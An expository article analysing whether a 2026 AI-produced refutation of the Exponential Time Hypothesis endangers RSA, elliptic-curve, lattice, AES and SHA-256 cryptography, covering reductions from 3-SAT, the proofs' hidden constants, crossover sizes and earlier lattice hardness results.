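Experts are well placed to say whether anyone has published an attack, because they follow the literature closely and a working method for recovering wallet keys would attract attention at once. The 6.26 million bitcoins whose public keys are visible provide further evidence. Anyone who could compute the private keys could take the coins, which is a large incentive to break ECDSA, but Stone found no sign by late October that anyone had done so. For RSA, America 2.0's *RSA Encryption* (2026), a tracker still in draft, reported on 28 November that no laboratory had published a factoring algorithm or shown a break of a real-size key.

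Such statements cover only public research. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams knew about OpenAI's refutation before the company announced it on 26 October. Shortly before the announcement, any other expert could truthfully have said that no published research had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but a listener who concluded that the hypothesis was safe would have been wrong. The delay before publication could be much longer for an attack on a cryptosystem, because a responsible discoverer would have good reason to withhold the details. Rumours of such discoveries spread in November without a named source, and Aaronson, the best-known person to repeat them, had not seen the work. By 5 December, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) had reported that unpublished findings at both companies had prompted official warnings.

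Experts' belief that a problem is hard is a different kind of evidence from their knowledge of the literature. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reproduces notes its author wrote about two years earlier on why researchers believe such conjectures. For P ≠ NP, the notes give two reasons besides personal opinion. The first is that many people have tried and failed to solve NP-complete problems quickly, which the author considered worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". The second, more persuasive reason is that a fast algorithm for one of these problems would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, which seems too much to expect.

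The author offered less support for a conjecture about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero. A simple method takes about n^2 steps, and the conjecture, which researchers widely believed, was that no method could be substantially faster. The difficulty of between 15 and 20 other problems depends on that of 3SUM, but no theorem connects it to the whole of NP. The author therefore relied mainly on the failure of attempts to find a faster method and on personal opinion. The author described the notes as dated, "but that's the point", when publishing them on 1 November, after the AI results.

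As with 3SUM, nobody has shown that a fast method for either of the problems behind RSA and ECDSA would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Confidence in them therefore comes mostly from long and well-motivated failure to find fast methods. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had that kind of support too, as well as a large family of equivalent problems, and it was false. Even Impagliazzo, who had helped to formulate it, was shocked. According to Alkan, he told *Science* that most researchers had expected stricter versions of the hypothesis to fall first. A modest improvement on brute force would have been enough to refute the strong version, but a single algorithm refuted both versions at once.

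This is a reason to give less weight to expert confidence that rests only on what people have failed to do, though it does not make elliptic curves easier to break. The same applies to confidence in their replacements. In *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, Cook (2026) observed on 28 November that lattice-based schemes, like RSA and elliptic curves, have a lot of mathematical structure, and saw no reason they would be immune to new discoveries. Few people expect a mathematical breakthrough to threaten AES or SHA-256, whose designs are much messier.

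Cook also gave a reason to doubt that AI laboratories were hiding a way to break public-key encryption. Mathematicians already believe most famous conjectures, he argued, so proving one only confirms an old idea, while an attack needs a new one. This is a fair point about the Riemann hypothesis, which was his example. It works less well for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because the models overturned a common belief by devising an algorithm, and an attack on a cryptosystem would also be an algorithm. The case that the refutation is harmless to wallets therefore has to rest on what this algorithm does and how slow it is, as Fortnow's and Alkan's reasons do, rather than on Cook's general argument.

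Drake's warning is harder to assess because it was a forecast of a worst case. Two months without a break do not refute "months not years", and a break in 2027 would not show that his October estimate of the odds was correct. His later statements are somewhat more definite. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026) reported on 1 December that Drake saw a window of risk in 2027 and 2028 from attacks that run on ordinary computers. A day later, EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026) reported that he again thought AI could expose weaknesses within months. Ethereum plans to replace ECDSA and two other algebraic schemes in an upgrade targeted for mid-2028, more than a year after the window will open if Drake is right.

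## Whether deployed cryptosystems rest on the hypothesis

A cryptosystem would rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis if someone had proved that a fast way to break it would also solve 3-SAT in subexponential time. That proof would require a reduction from 3-SAT to the cryptosystem, and no deployed system has one. The security argument for RSA is based on the assumed difficulty of factoring, and the argument for Bitcoin's and Ethereum's signatures is based on that of computing discrete logarithms on elliptic curves. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) identifies the lattice problems behind NIST's standards as Module-LWE for ML-KEM (encryption) and ML-DSA (signatures), and NTRU for FN-DSA, another signature scheme. AES and SHA-256 have no reduction from any famous problem.

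There is also reason to doubt that anyone will ever find such a reduction for RSA, because factoring is in both NP and coNP, the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is no. Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, states factoring as a yes/no problem: does the number N have a prime factor smaller than k? Such a factor proves that the answer is yes, and the full list of N's prime factors proves that it is no, because anyone can check that they are prime, that none is smaller than k, and that they multiply to N.

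3-SAT is in NP, but nobody knows a way to give every unsatisfiable formula a short, checkable proof that it has no solution. A polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to factoring would provide one. It would also make NP and coNP equal, and most complexity theorists believe they differ.

The same fact counts against RSA. According to Recht, problems in both classes tend to be easy, and he knew of only three that still lacked an efficient algorithm: factoring, discrete logarithms and a problem about untying knots. A few problems from game theory had been on the list until OpenAI published an efficient algorithm for them in late November. Anyone who trusts RSA has to believe that factoring is an exception. They had to believe this before October too, and the refutation doesn't make it any easier or harder to believe.

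### Worst cases and real keys

The new algorithms' time bound holds for every 3-SAT formula, including any formula whose solution is a private key. Cryptosystems therefore get no protection from the fact that the hypothesis concerns the hardest formulas while cryptography concerns randomly chosen keys. The algorithms are useless to an attacker only if they are too slow or the formula has too many variables.

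### Why the hypothesis and security are separate questions

The hypothesis was already false when Impagliazzo and Paturi stated it in 1999, yet by the time it was refuted in October 2026, nobody had published a break of RSA, AES or elliptic curves at the key sizes now in use. So cryptosystems can withstand every published attack even though the hypothesis is false. But attackers did not have a subexponential 3-SAT algorithm during those years, and now they do, so the record does not show that the algorithm is harmless.

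Deployed cryptosystems could also have been broken even if the hypothesis had been true. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm, which is 32 years old (Recht, 2026, *Cryptopocalypse*), solves factoring and discrete logarithms efficiently. Running it on a large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, but nobody knows how to use the algorithm to solve 3-SAT. A fast factoring method for ordinary computers would also have been compatible with the hypothesis.

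An attack can do serious damage and still take exponential time. In July 2026, Anthropic published a way to recover keys in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme based on lattices. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the attack is still exponential but roughly halves the scheme's security level. Halving a level of 128 bits would reduce the work from 2^128 operations to 2^64, which a large computing cluster can perform. HAWK was not in use, but it was well advanced in evaluation for a future standard.

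### The best published attacks

The table lists the best published attacks that run on ordinary computers and work against any properly generated key. Secret attacks may be faster.

| System | What an attacker has to do | Best published general attack | Work at a common size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | Factor the public key | Number field sieve: exponent grows roughly as the cube root of the key length | About 2^112 for 2,048 bits |
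| Elliptic-curve signatures | Compute a discrete logarithm | Pollard's rho: about 2^(n/2) steps for an n-bit key | About 2^128 for 256 bits |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA | Solve Module-LWE | Lattice reduction with sieving: about 2^(0.292b) steps for blocks of dimension b | By design, at least the work of finding an AES-128 key |
| AES-128 | Find the key | Biclique attack: slightly faster than trying every key | About 2^126 |
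| SHA-256 | Find two files with the same fingerprint | Birthday search | About 2^128 |

**RSA.** Factoring has had a subexponential algorithm for decades, in the strong sense that cryptographers give the word. For a number N, the number field sieve takes about

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps, apart from a correction that matters less as N grows. Without the correction, this gives about 2^117 steps for a 2,048-bit key, close to its official rating of 112 bits, and about 2^156 for a 4,096-bit key. Doubling the length of the key adds only a third to the exponent, whereas it would double the exponent of a fully exponential attack.

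RSA is still in use because its users moved to longer keys. Researchers factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999, a 768-bit one in 2009 and an 829-bit one in 2020, and 2,048 bits became the usual minimum. To provide the same security, RSA keys have to grow faster than the keys of systems such as AES. NIST rates a 128-bit AES key as equal in strength to a 3,072-bit RSA key, and a 256-bit AES key as equal to a 15,360-bit one.

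Translating factoring directly into 3-SAT would not improve on the number field sieve, even if the translation used as few variables as possible. The smaller prime factor of an RSA key has about half as many bits as the key, so a formula whose solution encodes that factor needs at least that many variables. The exponent in the running time of the new 3-SAT algorithms is almost proportional to the number of variables. For large keys, this is far more than the sieve's exponent, which grows roughly as the cube root of the key length. The new algorithms could only help with some smaller step inside a factoring method, and the theorem does not provide a way to use them there.

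**Elliptic curves.** Pollard's rho method takes a pseudo-random walk through the points of the curve until it reaches the same point by two different routes, which reveals the private key. The number of steps is roughly the square root of the number of points, or about 2^128 on a 256-bit curve. Victor Shoup proved in 1997 that no method can do substantially better if it only adds points and compares them. A faster attack would have to use something specific to the curve, such as the coordinates of its points. Shoup's theorem does not depend on any unproved hypothesis, so the refutation does not affect it.

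The argument that settles the matter for RSA does not work here, because 2^(n/2) is fully exponential. If someone could write the search for an n-bit key as a 3-SAT formula with only a few times n variables, the new algorithms would beat Pollard's rho for long enough keys. Even a theoretical advantage therefore depends on the size of the formula. The theorem does not supply a way to write the search as a formula, and the keys may have to be far longer than anyone could use before the new algorithms are faster.

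**Lattices.** The public key in LWE ("learning with errors") includes a large table of numbers. *Beyond LWE* (2026) explains how Module-LWE saves space by replacing ordinary integers with elements of an algebraic ring, each of which encodes a whole block of the table. The paper also cites a theorem of Adeline Langlois and Damien Stehlé that connects random instances of Module-LWE to the worst cases of certain problems on lattices with the same structure.

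Lattice cryptography thus has the link between worst-case and average-case hardness that RSA lacks, but the worst-case problems are lattice problems, not 3-SAT. They ask only for approximate answers, and Dorit Aharonov and Oded Regev showed in 2005 that such problems are in both NP and coNP. A reduction from 3-SAT to these problems is therefore as unlikely as one from 3-SAT to factoring.

The usual attack divides the lattice into blocks of dimension b and searches each one for short vectors. The heuristic estimate of 2^(0.292b) steps relies on plausible assumptions about how lattices behave. According to Ryan, the most practical attacks essentially ignore the ring structure.

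Lattice-based cryptography is the one family where the refutation has already led to new attacks. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation. The attacks run on ordinary computers and take "slightly subexponential" time.

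These attacks have not broken ML-KEM or ML-DSA. "Slightly subexponential" describes how the work grows as the lattices become larger without limit, while both standards use rings of one fixed degree, 256. Any attack that runs the new counting algorithm also has that algorithm's hidden constants, which are enormous, as Dias and Lima showed for OpenAI's proof. CIRG recommended that users continue moving to the standards and choose the highest security level each application can support.

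Lattice cryptography has also seen attacks with this kind of running time before. In 2015, Paul Kirchner and Pierre-Alain Fouque claimed a slightly subexponential method for a version of LWE with small errors, if the attacker has enough equations. Even so, NIST later chose lattice schemes as its main post-quantum standards.

The lecture slides *modeling the security of cryptography part 1 secret key* describe the main use of AES as stretching a 128-bit key into a very long string that seems indistinguishable from random bits. The assumption is that telling the difference takes about as much work as trying every key. In 2011, Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger found an attack that takes about 2^126 steps, a quarter of the work of trying every key, but it has made no practical difference.

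The hypothesis and its refutation are about how running time grows with problem size, so neither applies to AES-128, which is a single function of fixed size. An attacker would need an algorithm that takes fewer than 2^126 steps on this one function, and a theorem about growth cannot show that such an algorithm exists. The same reasoning applies to SHA-256.

A quantum computer would help less against AES than against RSA. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, would need about 2^64 steps to find a 128-bit key, and it must perform them one after another. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, quoted in an Ars Technica item that Whatschat reposted, pointed out that thousands of machines cannot split this search the way Bitcoin miners split theirs.

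### Writing the search for a key as a formula

The main objection is that anyone can turn the search for a key into a 3-SAT problem. Checking a guessed key is easy, so a logic circuit can do it, and a formula can describe the circuit. The podcast Security Cryptography Whatever explained that a 3-SAT solver would then search for an input that satisfies the formula, and "that answer could be the secret key". On this view, a faster algorithm for 3-SAT would give a faster attack on every cryptosystem.

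The translation exists, but the formula can have many more variables than the key has bits. The standard method, which Brunner and colleagues use in one of their proofs, adds a variable for the output of every gate in the circuit. Trying every n-bit key takes about 2^n steps however large the circuit is, whereas the running time of the new algorithms depends on N, the total number of variables in the formula.

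The speed-up is so small that it can make up for very few extra variables. If the hidden constant is 1, which is a generous assumption, and logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is N/2 even for a formula with 2^256 variables. The algorithm then beats trying every key only if the formula has fewer than twice as many variables as the key has bits. For 65,536 variables, the exponent is N, so there is no gain even if the translation adds no variables.

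*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* shows how this applies to graph problems. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT carries over to another problem if that problem has a SERF reduction to 3-SAT, a kind of translation that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane introduced. The reduction may itself take subexponential time, but the number of variables it produces must stay proportional to the size of the original problem. Many problems have such a reduction, including Vertex Cover, which asks for a smallest set of points that touches every link in a network.

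One can check the rules of these problems a few points at a time, and a solution that obeys them still does so after losing some points. A requirement that the solution be connected can fail after such a loss, because a chain of three points becomes disconnected without its middle point. The natural formula for this requirement needs about n log n variables, which is enough to cancel the gain.

The paper's second example is Paired Domination, in which the chosen points must form pairs of neighbours. This rule causes the same problem as connectedness because the natural formula records each point's partner, which again takes about n log n variables.

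*Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for a puzzle on a grid of k rows with k points each, where one must pick a point from every row so that every two chosen points are linked. There are k^k possible choices, or 2^(k log k). Recording the choice in each row takes about log k true/false variables, or about k log k in all, so trying every setting of the variables is roughly as much work as trying every choice directly.

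A rule against choosing two particular points together has to mention about 2 log k variables, but the new algorithms only work when the rules have a fixed maximum length. Breaking long rules into short ones adds variables. According to the paper, direct translations have either rules that are too long or too many variables. The exception is a grid in which very few pairs of rows contain points that are not linked, for which OpenAI's theorem does give a faster algorithm.

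The graph results show that being able to write a problem as a formula is not enough to preserve the gain, but they don't prove that every translation of a cryptographic problem loses it. Both papers are about graphs and consider only the natural translations. The refutation does give a subexponential algorithm for circuits whose size is proportional to the number of inputs, because one of the equivalent forms of the hypothesis concerns those circuits. The attacks on structured lattices that CIRG mentions also show that the theorem can be useful for a cryptographic problem.

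### What a real threat would require

To threaten a deployed system, an algorithm has to solve the problem behind that system, at the size in use, in a feasible number of steps. A much faster algorithm for satisfiability in general could do this. The faster it is, the more the translation into satisfiability can enlarge the problem before the algorithm loses its advantage over brute force. In the following table, L is the length of the formula and n is the number of bits that brute force has to search.

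| Time to solve satisfiability | Status | Formulas that still leave a subexponential search |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(L/√(log L)), with a constant in the exponent | Proved in October 2026 | L smaller than about n√(log n) |
| 2^(L/(log L)^2) | Open | L up to about n log n, and somewhat beyond |
| 2^(√L) | Open; would refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis | L smaller than about n^2 |
| L^(log L) | Open | L up to any fixed power of n |
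| A fixed power of L | Open; equivalent to P = NP | L up to any fixed power of n |

The second row belongs to a family of conjectures that Brunner and colleagues discuss. For each fixed c, the conjecture is that satisfiability cannot be solved in time 2^(L/(log L)^c). The October algorithms refute the conjectures for every c below one half, and those for larger c remain open. If the conjecture were also refuted for some c above 1, translations with n log n variables would no longer cancel the gain, which would weaken the main answer to the objection.

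That answer would fail completely at quasi-polynomial time, the fourth row. Brunner and colleagues point out that a translation that raises the problem's length to a fixed power would then multiply the exponent of the running time by only a constant. Every problem in NP would therefore have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, including key search in hypothetical versions of any of the four families that can grow without limit.

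Even an algorithm that solved satisfiability in L^(log L) steps for formulas of length L might not break the keys people use today. For a formula of length one million, that is about 2^397 steps, far more than it takes to try every 128-bit key. A proof that P = NP would be more serious, though the polynomial running time could still be too long for an attack to finish.

The other way is a fast algorithm for one specific problem, which needs no progress on 3-SAT. *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, a post by the blogger fprox, describes what looked like a case of this in August 2026. Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted a draft that claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, a problem about hidden symmetries. Regev had shown in 2004 that certain kinds of solution to this problem would also solve some lattice problems. The best previous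 quantum method, from 2005, took subexponential time. If correct, Simon's algorithm would have threatened some lattice-based systems once large quantum computers existed.

Other researchers refuted Simon's claim, in one case with a proof in Lean. But the claim was of a kind worth worrying about, because it gave a running time for a problem with a known connection to deployed cryptography. Anthropic's November announcement of a quantum algorithm for structured lattices is a claim of the same kind, and CIRG notes that the algorithm is separate from the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

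Smaller improvements can also matter if they apply at the sizes in use. An attack published at the CRYPTO 2026 conference reduced the work needed to break certain lattice schemes for computing on encrypted data by up to 13 bits, a factor of about 8,000. Of the 16 parameter sets examined, 12 fell below their 128-bit security target.

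## How large a problem must be before the new algorithms help

The running times that OpenAI and Anthropic proved describe what happens as formulas grow without limit, but an attacker has one formula of a fixed size and needs to know whether the new algorithms solve it faster than the old ones. In the days after OpenAI's algorithm was released, Dias and Lima took the proof as correct and calculated how large a formula must be before the guaranteed running time falls below the 2^n steps of brute force.

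### The unstated constant

Apart from a polynomial factor, OpenAI's general bound is 2^(C × n ln ln n/√(ln n)), where ln is the natural logarithm and C is a constant that the manuscript does not give. The hypothesis is false whatever the value of C. For every C, the bound also beats brute force once n is large enough that C × ln ln n/√(ln n) stays below 1. But ln ln n/√(ln n) shrinks so slowly that a small change in C greatly changes the n required.

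The manuscript also gives a better bound for formulas in which the number of rules is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables. The factor ln ln n then disappears, and the crossover comes where ln n equals C². Dias and Lima calculated both crossovers for a range of constants.

| C | General bound beats brute force beyond | Bound for few rules per variable beats brute force beyond |
|---|---|---|
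| 1 | 2 variables | 2 variables |
| 2 | 10^32 | 55 |
| 3 | 10^126 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 10^556 | 10^11 |
| 10 | 10^3,517 | 10^43 |
| 50 | 10^181,956 | 10^1,086 |

The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so if C were 3, the general bound would not guarantee a gain on any formula that could exist, while the other bound would guarantee one at about 8,000 variables. We cannot tell from the theorem alone which row applies.

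Brute force is also a weak baseline, since faster 3-SAT algorithms already exist. Even with C = 1, the general bound does not improve on Hertli's algorithm until n reaches about 10^78.

### The constant in OpenAI's proof

OpenAI's manuscript contains two algorithms. The one in the main text changes a formula until it splits into parts whose solutions are easier to count. Dias and Lima explain it with the earlier example of three switches, where one rule requires switch 1 or 2 to be on and the other requires switch 2 or 3. Both rules involve switch 2, so one can't count the solutions to each rule separately and multiply the two counts.

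The algorithm introduces a variable, T. In place of switch 2, the second rule uses a mixture of switch 3, with weight T, and switch 2, with weight 1 − T. Setting T to 0 gives back the original problem. At T = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the problem splits into two parts. Switches 1 and 2 have three valid settings and switch 3 has one, which gives a total of 3 × 1 = 3. At values of T other than 0 and 1, the total doesn't count anything, but it still lies on the line 5 − 2T. The line's height and slope at T = 1 are therefore enough to calculate its height at T = 0, which is the correct count, 5.

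In a large formula the line becomes a curve of high degree, and reconstructing it takes many dial positions or many rates of change at each position. The parts also don't separate completely, so the algorithm has to go through every combination of certain summaries, such as the number of switches that are on in each part. Smaller parts are quicker to count but need more summaries, and OpenAI's proof balances the two so that the total running time stays subexponential.

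The second algorithm, in an appendix, has the better running time. It turns the formula into a network and combines small tables of numbers along the links. Dias and Lima traced the constants through its proof for formulas with few rules per variable. The network has at least two links for each variable, and each link adds at least 16,077/√(log₂(n + m)) to the exponent of the guaranteed running time, where m is the number of rules. A single parameter, which the proof sets to 2^(−17), contributes a factor of about 362 to the 16,077.

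With two links per variable, the exponent stays above n until log₂(n + m) exceeds (2 × 16,077)², or about 10^9. The total number of variables and rules, n + m, then has more than a billion binary digits, and nobody could ever store a formula that large.

The threshold is higher still for random 3-SAT formulas with 4.26 rules per variable. These are a standard benchmark because formulas change from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable at about this density. If every variable appears at least three times, the network has about 45 links per variable. The constant C in the bound for formulas with few rules per variable is then about 6 × 10^5, and the guarantee beats brute force only once log₂ n exceeds about 5 × 10^11. Dias and Lima did not extract a constant for formulas with many rules per variable, because that part of the proof depends on another constant that OpenAI did not specify.

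Ruhollah Majdoddin's *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* cites a calculation by Stefan Szeider that the appendix algorithm tries every setting of the variables when the formula has fewer than 2^131,071 variables and rules. The main-text algorithm does the same below about 2^(10^10) variables. Both algorithms are brute force at these sizes, so a more careful analysis can't find a speed-up that a pessimistic proof missed.

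Researchers disagree about whether the proof requires an inequality in the appendix that holds at the start of the computation only if log₂(n + m) is at least 2^85. If it does, the crossover would come at a much larger problem size. V. Tulsyan, in a note, treats the inequality as a condition of the proof. Majdoddin argues that the proof needs only a weaker condition, which holds at far smaller sizes, and leaves the inequality out of the estimate. Dias and Lima's figure of 10^9 doesn't depend on who is right, since it is only a lower limit on the crossover.

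### A formula with 256 variables

For n = 256, ln n is about 5.55, ln ln n is about 1.71 and √(ln n) is about 2.35. The exponent in the general bound is therefore C × 256 × 1.71/2.35, or about 186 × C. The table compares this bound with other methods, including Konstantin Kutzkov's counting algorithm, which takes about 1.637^n steps.

| Method | Number of steps for n = 256 |
|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^256 |
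| General bound with C = 1 | 2^186 |
| General bound with C = 2 | 2^372 |
| Bound for random formulas with the extracted constant, 6 × 10^5 | about 2^65,000,000 |
| Kutzkov's counting algorithm | 2^182 |
| Hertli's algorithm, which finds one solution | 2^99 |

Doubling C turns a large gain over brute force into a large loss, and even with C = 1 the general bound is slightly worse than Kutzkov's algorithm. The figure of 65 million comes from the bound C × n/√(ln n), because the extracted constant applies to that bound and not the general one. On such a formula, OpenAI's algorithm would try all 2^256 settings rather than take that many steps.

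A Bitcoin private key also has 256 bits, but n counts the variables in a formula, and a formula for the key search needs more variables than the key has bits. With C = 1, if the formula has more than about 350 variables, the general bound exceeds the 2^256 steps needed to try every key. With the n log n overhead of the graph problems in *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times*, a 256-bit key would give 2,048 variables and a running time of about 2^1,500 steps.

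### The experiments

OpenAI's algorithm is brute force at every problem size a computer can handle, so Dias and Lima could not usefully compare its speed with that of older algorithms. Instead, they ran experiments on a desktop computer to check their calculations and test parts of the method.

In the most relevant one, Dias and Lima checked whether the constant of 16,077 reflects real work. The constant is based on an estimate of how many combinations the appendix algorithm has to go through. They counted the combinations exactly in three small cases, and the logarithm of the exact count was 87%, 87% and 90% of the logarithm of the estimate, with the largest case at 90%. The estimate is therefore somewhat too high in small cases, but not by nearly enough to bring the crossover within reach. They also calculated that the later stages of the algorithm, which the constant leaves out, would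 add about 15% to the exponent.

A test of the dial method used 30 random formulas with four to seven variables and two to four rules, and rewired the rules at random. The totals were computed by brute force at enough nonzero dial positions to determine the curve. The curve's reconstructed value at T = 0 matched the true number of solutions in all 30 cases. This confirms the algebra and the code but not the speed, because brute force supplied the totals.

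Dias and Lima proved a limit on how far the dial method can improve when it scores each rule directly. On random formulas with more than three rules per variable, this version almost always takes at least 2^(c√n) steps for some positive c, so better constants could not make it a polynomial-time algorithm. It is slow even on a simple chain, where each rule links one variable to the next and an ordinary program can count the solutions in linear time. Dias and Lima calculated that the minimum number of steps for a chain rises from 2^4 at 100 variables to 2^80 at a million. The appendix algorithm works differently and is not subject to these limits.

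For random formulas from SATLIB, a public collection of test formulas, the provable minimum was only about 2^4 to 2^6 steps. The sample had ten formulas at each of ten sizes from 20 to 250 variables. A minimum this low rules out very little, so the case against a practical speed-up at these sizes has to rest on the constants.

The last experiment used variable elimination, an older method that removes variables one at a time. Its results matched those of brute force on 100 SATLIB formulas with 20 variables and on 40 random formulas of the same size. On the SATLIB formulas, it took 0.004 seconds on average, while brute force took 0.78 seconds. At 50 variables, it would have needed tables with at least 2^34 entries, too many for the test, though Dias and Lima note that existing counting programs routinely handle such formulas.

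### Anthropic's algorithm and smaller constants

Dias and Lima's constants are specific to one proof. A different algorithm or a tighter proof could have much smaller ones, as Anthropic's algorithm already does. According to its paper, the bound for formulas with few rules per variable beats brute force only when the formula has more than about 2^8,000 rules. On 30 October, Majdoddin compared the algorithm with the best existing ones, a harder test than brute force, and then lowered the crossovers by tightening the proof.

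| Type of 3-SAT formula | Crossover for Anthropic's proof as published | Crossover after Majdoddin's changes |
|---|---|---|
| One rule per variable | 2^33,858 rules | about 2^420 rules |
| 4.26 rules per variable | 2^552,042 rules | 2^10,766 rules |
| Any number of rules per variable | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables | 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables (estimate) |

The improvement in the first row is vast, but 2^420 is still about 10^126. These figures omit smaller terms in the running time, so the true crossovers of the proved bounds are higher. Majdoddin also estimated crossovers for OpenAI's appendix algorithm. With every improvement that seemed justified, including unproved ones, the crossover for one rule per variable fell to about 2^370,000.

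The numbers are so large because Anthropic's algorithm translates the formula into a network of points and works in levels. Each level reduces the work per bit of the network by about 30%, but roughly squares the number of points needed, which doubles that number's length in digits. For formulas with no limit on the number of rules per variable, the algorithm needs about 25 levels to overtake existing methods, which multiplies the length by more than 30 million.

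Majdoddin proved that smaller constants alone can't overcome this. For general 3-SAT, no algorithm that keeps Anthropic's translation and, like Anthropic's algorithm, arranges the points at each level in a grid can overtake existing methods below about 2^6,000 variables. That figure depends on an estimate of the translated network's size, so a more compact translation could lower it. A second result applies to every problem, not only 3-SAT. With the components Anthropic used, the levels can't help on inputs of fewer than 2^56 rules. Storing a formula of that size could take more than a million terabytes, because each rule names three variables.

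Neither result rules out a practical subexponential algorithm of another kind. Majdoddin identified one possible way around the first limit, which would use components that link three or more groups of points at once, but nobody has built suitable ones.

Mazor and Pass published an elementary refutation in November that uses a different method. Cook's account of it gives no constants or crossover point, and a shorter proof does not necessarily have smaller constants.

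## Research in cryptography that had used the hypothesis

The refutation affects cryptography most directly through its research literature. Several theorists had proved that if 3-SAT takes exponential time, so do certain problems that cryptographers care about. The proofs are still correct, but their premise is now known to be false, so they no longer give any reason to think those problems are hard.

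### Lower bounds for lattice problems

The main examples concern lattices. A lattice is the set of points you can reach by adding whole-number multiples of a fixed set of vectors, called a basis. The Shortest Vector Problem (SVP) is to find the shortest nonzero vector in the lattice, and the Closest Vector Problem (CVP) is to find the lattice point nearest to a given target. Both get harder as n, the number of basis vectors, increases.

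In 2017, Huck Bennett, Alexander Golovnev and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz showed in *On the Quantitative Hardness of CVP* how to turn satisfiability into a search for the lattice point closest to a target. Each true/false variable gets its own basis vector, which is added once if the variable is true and left out if it is false. For the rule "x or y", one coordinate of the lattice point is 2x + 2y, and the target's is 3. The two differ by 3 if both variables are false, but by only 1 if at least one is true. Further coordinates with much larger numbers penalise any multiple of a basis vector other than 0 or 1, so the closest lattice point corresponds to the setting that obeys the most rules.

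A rule with three variables is harder to express. The distance has to be the same whether one, two or three of the variables are true, and larger when none are. Euclidean distance can't do this because its square is quadratic, and a quadratic that has the same value at 1, 2 and 3 also has that value at 0.

Mathematicians also measure length with the ℓ_p norm, which raises the size of each coordinate to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. Setting p = 2 gives Euclidean length. When p is not an even number, suitable coordinates exist for rules of any length, so a k-SAT formula with n variables becomes a CVP problem with exactly n basis vectors. The Euclidean case requires first breaking long rules into two-variable rules, which adds variables and weakens the resulting bound.

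Divesh Aggarwal and Stephens-Davidowitz followed in 2018 with *(Gap/S)ETH Hardness of SVP*. Its main premise is Gap-ETH, a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under Gap-ETH, exponential time is necessary even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every setting of the variables breaks at least a certain fraction of the rules. The table gives the main bounds for exact problems. Aggarwal and Morolia (2026) summarise these bounds and later work in *How to Round Spiky Balls into Submission*.

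| Problem | Premise | Running time ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| CVP, p not an even number | Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis | 2^((1−ρ)n) for every ρ above zero |
| CVP, every finite p, including Euclidean | Exponential Time Hypothesis | 2^(o(n)) |
| SVP, p above 2 | Gap-ETH | 2^(o(n)) |
| SVP, p from 1 to 2, including Euclidean | Gap-ETH and an assumption that some lattices have exponentially many shortest vectors | 2^(o(n)) |

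All three hypotheses in the middle column are now known to be false. Refuting the original hypothesis also refuted Gap-ETH, because an algorithm that decides whether a formula is satisfiable can also distinguish satisfiable formulas from those that are far from satisfiable.

Other evidence that these problems are hard does not depend on the hypothesis. Exact CVP is still NP-hard in every ℓ_p norm, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would make P equal to NP. Peter van Emde Boas conjectured in 1981 that Euclidean SVP is also NP-hard, but this was not proved until 1998, when Miklós Ajtai gave a reduction that makes random choices. Wan recently gave a reduction without random choices, according to *Deterministic Parameterized Inapproximability of the Shortest Vector and Minimum Distance Problems* (Hirahara, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

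In a related result, Hirahara and colleagues proved that SVP is W[1]-hard when the parameter is d, the maximum length of the vector sought. Exhaustive search takes about (dn)^(d^p) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent, so the power of n grows with d. W[1]-hardness is the standard evidence that no algorithm can keep that power fixed as d increases. The reduction needs no unproved assumption, but treating it as evidence of hardness requires assuming FPT ≠ W[1], this area's counterpart to P ≠ NP. Researchers could once derive FPT ≠ W[1] from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but they now have to assume it separately.

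### Why the bounds never covered encryption

The lower bounds apply to finding the exact answer, or one that is too long by at most a constant factor. Lattice encryption relies on problems that allow much larger errors. An attacker may succeed with a vector longer than the shortest one by a factor that grows as a power of n, and *Beyond LWE* stresses that this approximation factor determines how hard the problem is.

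Arora, Babai, Stern and Sweedyk proved that the closest vector problem (CVP) is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor, as *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction* (2026) recounts. Later work extended this hardness to factors of n^(c/log log n), which grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. Aggarwal and Morolia also cite a recent industrial manuscript that announces hardness for a factor of n^(1/(200p)). In the Euclidean norm (p = 2), that factor is n^(1/400), or about 1.02 for a lattice with 1,000 basis vectors.

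Aharonov and Regev showed that approximating CVP to within a factor of about √n or more, which is 32 for the same lattice, is in both NP and coNP. This makes a reduction from 3-SAT unlikely at those factors. The security proofs for lattice encryption rely on factors larger than √n.

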